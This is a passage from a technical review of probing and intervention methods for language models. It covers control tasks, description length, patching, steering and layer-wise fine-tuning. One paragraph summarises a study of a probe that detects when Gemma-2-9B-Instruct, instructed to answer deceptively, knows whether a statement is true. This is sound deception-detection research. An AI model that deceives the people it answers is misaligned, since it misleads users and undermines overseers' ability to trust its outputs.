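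Testing the probe on pairs from another domain shows whether it has learned something specific to its training texts, such as Cochrane's house style. Zhang, Baldridge and He tested a small neural network on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, using a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision and recall. The network scored 46.0 when trained without any PAWS examples, 70.5 when trained on Quora and PAWS questions, and 92.9 when trained with PAWS examples from Wikipedia. So some of what it learned from the PAWS questions carried over to Wikipedia, but far from all of it. For Magical, one could train the probe on Cochrane and eLife and test it on PLOS Genetics.

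Answer consistency needs a different baseline. A probe may predict that a model will give conflicting answers only because it detects that the question is ambiguous, which one could tell without that model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict which prompts will derail a 70-billion-parameter model. In the later layers, these probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses being predicted. More than half of the larger model's advantage over guessing was therefore available from another model reading the same prompts.

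Subtracting any of these baselines from the probe's accuracy cannot improve the choice of layers. A word-overlap score is the same for all layers, so subtracting it leaves their ranking unchanged. Hard pairs can change the ranking, because a probe on a layer that represents only the topic will fail on them. A researcher selecting layers should therefore rank them by accuracy on hard pairs, and use the baselines to check that those pairs are hard.

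### Untrained networks and control tasks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still mixes information from different words. If a probe does as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) report a similar case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. A linear probe got 96.6% right on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% right on the output of an untrained network given the same word vectors.

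One explanation is that many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can recognise the word and memorise its tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented the control task. They gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so the probe could only memorise them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

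| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network barely beats the linear probe on real tags but is far better at memorising random ones. This is a strong argument for linear probes. The comparison of layers matters more here: accuracy favours the first layer by 0.6 points, and selectivity favours the second by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. (Rizwan and colleagues likewise found word identity easiest to read in the earliest layers of newer models.)

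A researcher cannot directly use selectivity to rank layers for a pair probe. A control task works only if the same items recur in the training and test data, as words do. If the researcher has kept all test texts out of training, as they should, the probe cannot predict the random labels of those texts. Control accuracy will then be about 50% at every layer, so selectivity will rank the layers in the same order as accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of task, where control accuracy stayed at the baseline at every layer.

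Selectivity can also give odd results when items do recur. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties during the training of two Pythia models. It was negative throughout for two grammatical properties, because word identity was easier to read than the grammar. For many of the other properties, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the accuracy curve but was shifted up or down.

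A control designed around the suspected shortcut is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve the task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position still predicts the label but nothing else about the state does. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

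For paired texts, one could group the pairs by word overlap and shuffle the match labels within each group. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use overlap, so any advantage the real probe has over it comes from something else. If the mismatched pairs were made by pairing texts at random, most groups would contain only matches or only mismatches. Shuffling would then change almost no labels, and the real probe's advantage would be close to zero. That result would be correct, because overlap alone nearly separates matches from mismatches in such data.

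Shuffling labels can't reveal every shortcut. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to read how much of a task a robot had left to do. It explained 95% of the variation, and probes at that layer did far better with real labels than with shuffled ones. But when they changed the object in the instruction, the probe's output hardly moved, so it was probably using only the camera images. A second probe, trained at a later layer on examples that included changed instructions, did respond to the instruction. It explained only 33% of the variation, partly because the changed examples had only rough labels.

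### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Someone who already has the activations would need only a short message to recover the labels if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

In the online version, the sender divides the labels into S blocks and sends the first without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length in bits is

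L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose 1,000 pairs are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first 100 yes-or-no labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe at layer 12 gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first block, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe at layer 20 gives a probability of 0.6 after the first block, 0.75 after the second and 0.9 after the third, the total is about 348 bits. Both probes reach 0.9, but the one at layer 12 does so with fewer pairs.

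Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a neural-network probe. Each cell shows the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Code length also ranks the layers more reliably than accuracy does. Accuracy was 97.48% at the first layer and 97.31% at the second with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, while the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart. The choice of layer can still depend on the measure, because the first layer is better by code length and the second is better by selectivity in the same experiment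 (7.9 points against 5.6).

Voita and Titov also compared trained and untrained networks on seven tasks, and the code was nearly always shorter for the trained network. An exception was the task most like a pair probe, deciding whether two phrases in a text refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 bits against 65,000), but a second method of measuring code length gave a slightly shorter code for the untrained one.

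Researchers still use the method. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task to study a time-series model, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends the same kind of code for analysing fine-tuning. Hard pairs are also necessary, because word overlap is a simple rule that a probe can learn from a few examples, so easy pairs will produce a short code too.

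### What differs between layers is ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea that probes measure how much information a model's activations contain. Let T be the label, S the text and R the activations for the whole text. The mutual information I(T; R) is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. The model computes R from S, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If no two texts produce the same activations, one could in principle recover S from R, so I(T; R) is also at least I(T; S), and the two are equal.

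This argument applies to every layer whose activations differ between texts. Layer 20 then contains exactly as much information about whether two texts match as layer 2 or the texts themselves. A perfect probe would score the same at every layer, so the differences between layers that real probes show can only reflect how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study but argue that the field needs a better definition of it. Code length is one candidate.

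They also criticise control tasks because the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the related concern that high control accuracy is not due to the probe alone if the activations themselves identify each word.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. That makes sense for estimating information, but it wouldn't help in choosing layers, because accuracy varies less from layer to layer as the probe improves. A linear probe is easier to defend here because attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the (normalised) residual stream by a matrix. The next layer can therefore easily extract linearly readable information, though the model may not use it.

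### Does probe accuracy predict fine-tuned performance?

Probing takes much less computing than fine-tuning, so it would be useful if probing results predicted fine-tuning performance. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested this on 25 models with 12 layers each. Five were standard models such as RoBERTa, and the other 20 were versions that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text. The researchers fine-tuned every model on six tasks, two of which involved recognising paraphrases. They also ran seven probing tasks at each layer, such as detecting a sentence's tense or whether two neighbouring words had changed places. The probing took about two hours of computing, compared with about 30 for the fine-tuning.

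Each model thus had 84 probe accuracies. A linear formula using three of them predicted fine-tuned performance with 42% to 81% less error than one using three random numbers. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers picked the best of 95,284 possible sets of three for each task. (*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found much less inflation, 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, when choosing the best of only 12 layers.) Still, probe accuracy clearly helps predict how well a model will fine-tune.

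The most predictive layers were often early ones. Layer 1 accuracy on two probing tasks (judging the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and whether its object is singular or plural) helped explain performance on all six fine-tuning tasks. Zhu and colleagues warn against confusing the most predictive layers with those where probes are most accurate, although they don't compare the two directly. The distinction makes sense, because if every model scores 95% at layer 9, those scores can't help predict which model will do better. Scores ranging from 60% to 80% at another layer might be very useful.

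No newer study seems to repeat this test with current models. Even a successful repeat wouldn't show whether to put the adapters in layer 9 or layer 3, because Zhu and colleagues compared whole models and never trained selected layers. Their results can help someone decide which model to fine-tune.

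## Intervention experiments: does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe shows that information is available at a layer, but not that the model uses it there. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's activations partway through a run and see whether the output changes. The usual methods are removal, patching and steering, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same layer.

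### Removal, patching and steering

Removal deletes a direction from an activation. Take the probe's weight vector w, scale it to length 1 and call the result v. Then

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v gives h′ = (0, 4). w·h′ is then 0 for every text, so the probe gives them all the same score. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′. If its answers get worse, it was probably using information along v.

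Removing the probe's direction may leave the same information in other directions. A thorough researcher therefore fits a new probe to what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Worse performance after the removal is only weak evidence that the model used the information, since a model may do worse after losing any part of its activations. Researchers usually control for this by removing an equal number of random directions.

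Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run MedGemma-4B on the two wordings of the pleural effusion question that it answered differently, copy the layer 17 vector at the last token from the run that favoured yes into the run that favoured no, and let the second run finish. If the answer became yes, something in that vector would be enough to change it. Patching needs no probe, but it copies the whole vector, so it shows where the relevant information is but not what it is.

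Steering adds a fixed vector v to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v can come from a probe or from the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts. Steering tests whether adding v changes behaviour in the intended way. It doesn't directly test whether the model normally uses v, because later layers may respond to a change that ordinary text never produces.

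Negative results from any of these methods need careful interpretation. If a researcher removes information from one token at layer 10, attention at layer 11 may retrieve it from another token.

### Information the model has no use for

Some of the first evidence on this question came from changing the training data instead of the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They compared networks trained on this set with networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

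A probe could read tense about equally well after either kind of training. In one type of network, it scored 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Today's much larger language models probably represent even more properties that any one task doesn't need, because they are pretrained on a huge range of texts.

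In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied repeated removal to the final layer of BERT. They removed six grammatical and related properties, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time. The table gives results for four of the six properties.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
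|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 points, but removing that information did not lower BERT's score. Removing named-entity information lowered the score by 11 points, even though the probe for it beat guessing by only 7. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

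The method works poorly for properties encoded in many directions. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting the same number of random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. The phrase result also depends on the set-up. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. If so, a probe at the last layer reads information that the model no longer uses.

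### Layers where decoding and effect come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching at every layer of a small vision transformer. This 12-layer model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no mistakes. The model takes its answer from an extra token, called CLS, which gathers information from the patches.

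Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's activation from the first run into the second (patching) changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square is in both images, so its activation must have contained information about the total. But a linear probe could not accurately predict the count from object tokens at these layers. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate on these tokens, and patching them had no effect. For the CLS token, probe accuracy passed 90% by the middle layers, while patching changed the answer only in the final layers.

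There is a simple explanation for the final layers. The model computes its answer from the CLS vector alone, so the other tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention step. A language model likewise predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. A probe that averages over all tokens in the final layer may therefore get its high score mostly from vectors that can no longer influence the next word.

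The middle layers are harder to explain. In a test with three shapes, patching one shape's token into an image that contained only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The tokens may carry only a rough count, which would be enough to move the answer in the right direction but not enough for a probe to predict the exact number. Huang and Chang saw similar patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with the same trained model.

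A probe can also score perfectly at every layer, which gives no information about which layers matter. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both images and text use image-related directions when they reason about space in words. They fitted a probe in Chameleon-7B to distinguish navigation problems, which ask whether a list of moves leads back to the start, from Boolean logic problems. It scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. The probe could tell them apart by vocabulary alone, because navigation problems contain words like "left" and "forward" and logic problems contain "True" and "False".

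They then removed the direction that separates text tokens from image tokens, one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. Removing it at layer 6 or 7 lowered accuracy by about 21 points, and at any of layers 0 to 4 by at most 6. Removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect.

This isn't a direct test of what the probe reads, because the probe's label was the type of problem and the removed direction concerned images and text. A probe restricted to the removed direction reached 1.000 at layer 5, but it scored higher on average over layers 7 to 15 than over layers 0 to 6, so it would not have picked out layer 5 either. Navigation problems have two possible answers, yet Chameleon-7B was right on only 42.0% before the removal and 14.4% after it, probably because it often failed to give either answer.

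Another of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the opposite mismatch. Removing the text-image direction around layer 8 badly damaged reasoning about coloured objects. Yet a probe restricted to that direction could tell navigation from logic only 54.0% of the time, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%, so a researcher choosing directions by probe accuracy would have discarded the text-image direction.

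### Which parts of a probe direction matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

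Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and mainly changed the probe's score. Removing random features flipped 1%.

The results are less negative than the title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes into account how active each feature is, and removing those flipped 17.6%. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. A probe's largest weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, even when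 its overall direction is a good one. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so it doesn't test whether probe accuracy identifies the right layer.

### Editing the components that a consistency probe selects

The closest published case for answer consistency is by Yang and colleagues. For three of their five tests, they had GPT-4 write 30 versions of an instruction, such as a request to label a sentence as positive or negative. They used 24 for training, which gives 276 pairs of wordings for each training example. They ran the chat version of Llama 2 7B on these prompts, then sampled 250 pairs whose answers agreed and 250 whose answers didn't. They fitted the probes on 400 of these pairs and ranked the probes on the other 100.

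Each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs got its own probe. The probe's input was the component's last-token outputs for the two prompts, side by side. Accuracy was around 50% in the early layers, and the components with high probe accuracy were concentrated in layers 11 to 32. With about a thousand probes and 100 test pairs, some high scores will be due to chance.

A linear probe on side-by-side vectors can't compare the two outputs. It can only learn which individual prompts tend to get unstable answers, so even a head that completely determined the answer could score little better than chance. Yang and colleagues are therefore not justified in concluding that the early layers have a negligible influence on consistency.

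After choosing the components with the most accurate probes, they add a fixed vector to each one's output:

output′ = output + αb, where b = m(agree) − m(all)

Here m(agree) is the component's average output over prompts from agreeing pairs, and m(all) is its average over all prompts. The two kinds of pair are about equally common, so m(all) lies halfway between the averages for agreeing and disagreeing pairs, and b is half the gap between those averages. With α = 5, the edit moves every output by 2.5 times the gap, so a typical output from a disagreeing pair ends up 1.5 gaps beyond the agreeing average.

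This push doesn't use the probe's weights, so the probe determines only where to edit. The push moves each prompt towards the kind that gets stable answers, without comparing the prompt with its paraphrase.

The table compares the original model, the edited model and a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The first three rows give accuracy and its standard deviation across instructions, which should be low. The last two give accuracy and the average similarity between answers to paraphrases of the same question, which should be high.

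| Test | Original | Edited | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 67.15%, 5.36 | 68.62%, 4.47 | 80.14%, 2.40 |
| RobustSST2 (positive or negative?) | 85.66%, 4.88 | 89.90%, 4.54 | 91.39%, 1.94 |
| RobustBOOLQ (yes-or-no questions) | 46.40%, 10.55 | 57.50%, 5.10 | 81.80%, 3.87 |
| PopQA, sports | 50.83%, 0.79 | 53.20%, 0.80 | 74.03%, 0.95 |
| PopQA, capitals | 73.33%, 0.73 | 74.36%, 0.77 | 70.89%, 0.91 |

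Editing improved both measures on all five tests, but some gains are tiny. RobustMRPC has 408 test cases, so the rise from 67.15% to 68.62% means 280 right answers instead of 274. The researchers also chose test prompts partly by running the model and keeping wordings that gave conflicting answers. This makes the original model look less stable than it is, so almost any change to it might seem to help.

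The RobustMRPC experiments include a kind of control that Magical lacks, which tests whether just any change would help. Editing randomly chosen components gave an accuracy of 61.51%, compared with 68.62% for the same number of components chosen with the probe, and the standard deviation rose to 10.86. Pushing the probe-chosen components in random directions gave 64.46%. Both the choice of components and the direction of the edit therefore seem to matter.

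Most of that 7.1-point difference, however, comes from the random edits harming the model. Editing random components did 5.6 points worse than leaving the model unedited, while editing the chosen ones did only 1.5 points better. The control mainly shows that the chosen components can take a large push without breaking the model, which is weaker than showing that they cause the inconsistency. Depth might explain why the random edits did more harm. On RobustSST2, editing 25 components worked best, and 25 drawn at random would include about 8 from the first ten layers, where a disturbance passes through most of the model. A fairer comparison would have drawn random components from layers 11 to 32, preferably several times and with pushes of equal size. The researchers report one result for the random choice, on one test.

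Fine-tuning did much better than editing on every measure except accuracy on capitals. Both used the same number of examples, but fine-tuning learned from correct answers, while editing used only whether answers agreed. Fine-tuning took 1.7 to 2.8 GPU hours per test, compared with about 0.1 for editing. Editing the fine-tuned model added almost nothing, with accuracy going from 91.39% to 91.51% on RobustSST2 and staying at 81.80% on RobustBOOLQ. Yang and colleagues never fine-tuned only the components the probe chose, so their experiments don't show whether those are good places to train.

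### Steering at the layer where the probe does best

If probe accuracy showed where a model uses information, steering should work best at the layers where probes are most accurate. Several recent papers have compared probe accuracy with steering effectiveness.

The most negative result comes from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which describes experiments on steering the emotion of output from models that handle text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the layer with the best probe was no more effective than steering in a random direction. Steering several middle-to-late layers was about 26 times stronger. That ratio overstates the advantage of the later layers, since it compares one layer with many. But across three model designs, the layer with the best probe could be almost anywhere, while steering worked best between about 50% and 75% depth.

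Results from speech models are more mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) uses probes to read a speaker's sex or age and steering to try to make transcription fairer. For sex in Whisper, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9, while steering did best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. Probing would have been a good way to choose the layer to steer in HuBERT but useless in Whisper, and a researcher could not have known which case applied from the probe results alone.

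Bajwa and Poesio avoid the problem by measuring detection and steering separately. They chose the detector's layer by detection performance. To choose where to steer, they tested the effect of steering at every layer and took the best group of five adjacent layers, because the effect was spread across neighbouring layers. This takes more compute than fitting probes, but it doesn't require training the model.

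Some evidence also suggests that better probes find more useful directions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions associated with capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer. Removal had no effect in the models where the probe scored 0.632 and 0.710. In the model where it scored 0.778, removal lowered the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. The score of 0.632 was statistically significant, so beating chance did not guarantee that removal would have an effect. Three models that differ in other ways are not enough to establish a threshold, but weak probes may explain some of the failures of steering.

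### When the intervention itself fails

An intervention often fails because of the method used, even when the model does use the direction the probe found. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering with probe weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Tracking the effect through the model showed that it disappeared within a few layers, but when a range of layers was steered, it lasted to the output. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the single-layer test that the direction was irrelevant.

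*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning, and asks whether a probe that reads a candidate answer has found a decision or only the name the model is about to write. To test this causally, the researchers steered Qwen3.5-4B at layer 20 towards a different candidate. They first checked the steering at the point where the model writes its final answer, where it should have worked if it worked anywhere. It changed none of 400 answers, so they called the steering experiment uninterpretable.

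They then tried patching, replacing the model's whole activation at layer 20 just before it named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. Layer 20 therefore affected what the model wrote next, although steering there had failed. Han and colleagues point out that this result is close to expected, since a vector just before a name has to contain whatever produces the name. The patch hardly ever changed the final answer.

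The same direction at the same layer can look essential or irrelevant, depending on the intervention. Zhang and colleagues removed the text-image direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy on coloured-object problems fell by 75.7 points. Steering, which here meant adding a fixed amount of that direction, changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. They suggest that the model already uses the direction about as much as it can, so adding more doesn't help. Removal is the better test here of whether a layer matters, because steering alone would have made layer 8 look irrelevant.

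A faulty steering tool can't explain every null result, though. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common label. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so it was working. In the runs Liu examined in detail, steering also changed 38% to 56% of the answers.

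Removing the error direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The error information therefore seems to be mixed with something the model needs, so a fixed edit disturbs both. Liu then trained a small non-linear network to edit the activations, using the same examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The gain is modest, but it matters for choosing layers. Fine-tuning is also a learned change and can do much more than add a fixed vector, so a layer where every fixed edit fails may still be a good one to train.

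## Fine-tuning experiments: located layers against other layers

Someone who chooses layers with a probe expects training those layers to work better than training others. The most direct test is to train each set separately and compare the results. Several groups have run this kind of test, but most located their layers with something other than a linear probe, and none of the studies below used a pair probe.

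### Probe-chosen attention heads against random ones

The closest test of linear probes is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025). Wang and Veitch repeated the truthfulness experiment of Li and colleagues, whose probe is probably similar to Magical's. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They fitted a logistic probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B (32 layers of 32 heads) to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate.

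They first tried simple steering on the heads the probe chose, using the difference between each head's average outputs on true and false answers as the direction. For comparison, they steered 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads. They scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't score well by giving noncommittal answers. Steering the probe's heads gave clearly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

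The random heads may have done worse than the heads the probe chose only because the method gave them poor steering directions. The same activations determine both the probe's accuracy and the steering direction. If a head's outputs for true and false answers overlap heavily, the probe will do badly there, and the difference between the averages, which sets the steering direction, will be mostly noise. A fairer test would use training to find the best edit for each set of heads.

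That requires a version of LoRA that acts through chosen heads only. Let o be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, 128 numbers each and 4,096 in total, and let W be the matrix that turns o into the attention's contribution to the residual stream. Ordinary LoRA of rank 1 changes the stream by (a·o)b, where a and b are trainable vectors. Here b is a direction in the residual stream and has no separate part for each head. Wang and Veitch therefore replace b with Wb, which gives

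new stream = old stream + (a·o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

where bₕ is the part of b that belongs to head h and Wₕ is the matching block of W. Setting bₕ to zero for all other heads makes the edit write only through the chosen ones. Simple steering is the special case in which bₕ is a fixed direction and the strength a·o is a constant. Training adjusts both, and the strength can vary from token to token. (The vector a can still read every head in the layer, so a random head can borrow information from a better neighbour. This makes the test somewhat easier for random heads.)

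The edit was trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, with a loss that raises the odds of the true answer over the false one by a set amount. Training through all the heads gave nearly perfect results, far better than steering. Training through the 16 heads chosen by the probe did about as well. Training through 16 random heads was often just as good, even though the same random sets had looked useless under steering.

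To check whether 16 heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit through each one separately. Five of these edits worked as well as training through all the heads, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. Each edit has only 4,096 + 128 = 4,224 trainable numbers, in a model with 7 billion. If the sample was typical, around 200 of the model's heads would each be enough alone. The other 19 edits did worse, so location still matters for an edit this small, but choosing heads by high probe accuracy would have missed the five that worked.

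The heads the probe chose kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The probe also learned from fixed answers, so it may have found heads that affect how the model rates text someone else wrote rather than what it writes itself.

Fine-tuning is much more like the optimised edit than like steering, so the probe's better result in the first experiment is poor evidence for using probes to choose which layers to fine-tune. The study covers one older model and one property, truthfulness. It tested attention heads rather than whole layers, but training has far more freedom in a layer than in a head, so the choice of layers would probably matter even less.

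### Causal tracing, and trying every location

A similar problem had already appeared with causal tracing, a stronger way of locating information, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* The method adds random noise to the vectors for "Paris" in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

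The researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, recalled correctly. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single layer, and repeated this at nine layers. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to one matrix in an MLP.

Editing worked almost everywhere. On a scale where 100% is a perfect edit, the average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The tracing results were no help in predicting which edits would work. At layer 6, tracing and editing success had a correlation of −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Knowing only which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. (Since only the last layer did badly on average, its failure probably accounts for much of the 94.7%.)

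Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five neighbouring layers, and tested other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In every case, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

This result is more worrying for layer selection than a failed probe would be, because causal tracing tests functional relevance directly and still didn't find the best layers to edit. The doubtful assumption here is that training works best at the layers where the model uses the information.

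In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried every layer of Llama 3 8B instead of first locating which ones to train. They did five separate runs for each of the 32 layers, 160 in all, training either the whole layer, its attention part, its MLP, or one of two matrices in the MLP. In each run, they trained the model to give new answers to 1,000 questions.

Fine-tuning at nearly every location in the model gave near-perfect success on the original questions. The new answers carried over to paraphrased questions best after training in early layers, around 3 to 8. They carried over less well after training in the middle layers, and somewhat better again after training around layers 20 to 25. General ability, measured with maths, knowledge and translation tests, held up best after training in later layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed broadly the same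 patterns.

The paraphrase curve is directly relevant because giving the same new answer to a reworded question is a form of answer consistency. The curve dips in the middle layers, where several of the measurements of shared meaning peak, so someone who chose layers from the translation curve might have trained the worst layers for this purpose. The comparison is loose because learning a new fact is a different task from treating two wordings alike.

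Earlier researchers had often trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. In the same paper, Yang, Tang and colleagues instead made ordinary passes through the whole set of facts. For one LoRA variant on Llama 3 8B, this raised success from 3.8% to 90.5% without changing which parts of the model were trained. If the training procedure is that bad, a comparison of layers may mostly measure which ones it harms least.

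### Adapters for paraphrases in MedGemma-4B

Sadanandan and Behzadan come closest to the problem of paired texts, because they trained a model to give the same answer to paraphrased questions. They located their layers with a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. They collected 158 cases in which MedGemma-4B gave opposite answers to two wordings of a question, and looked for features at layer 17 that differed between the wordings. In one case, a feature had a value of 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?".

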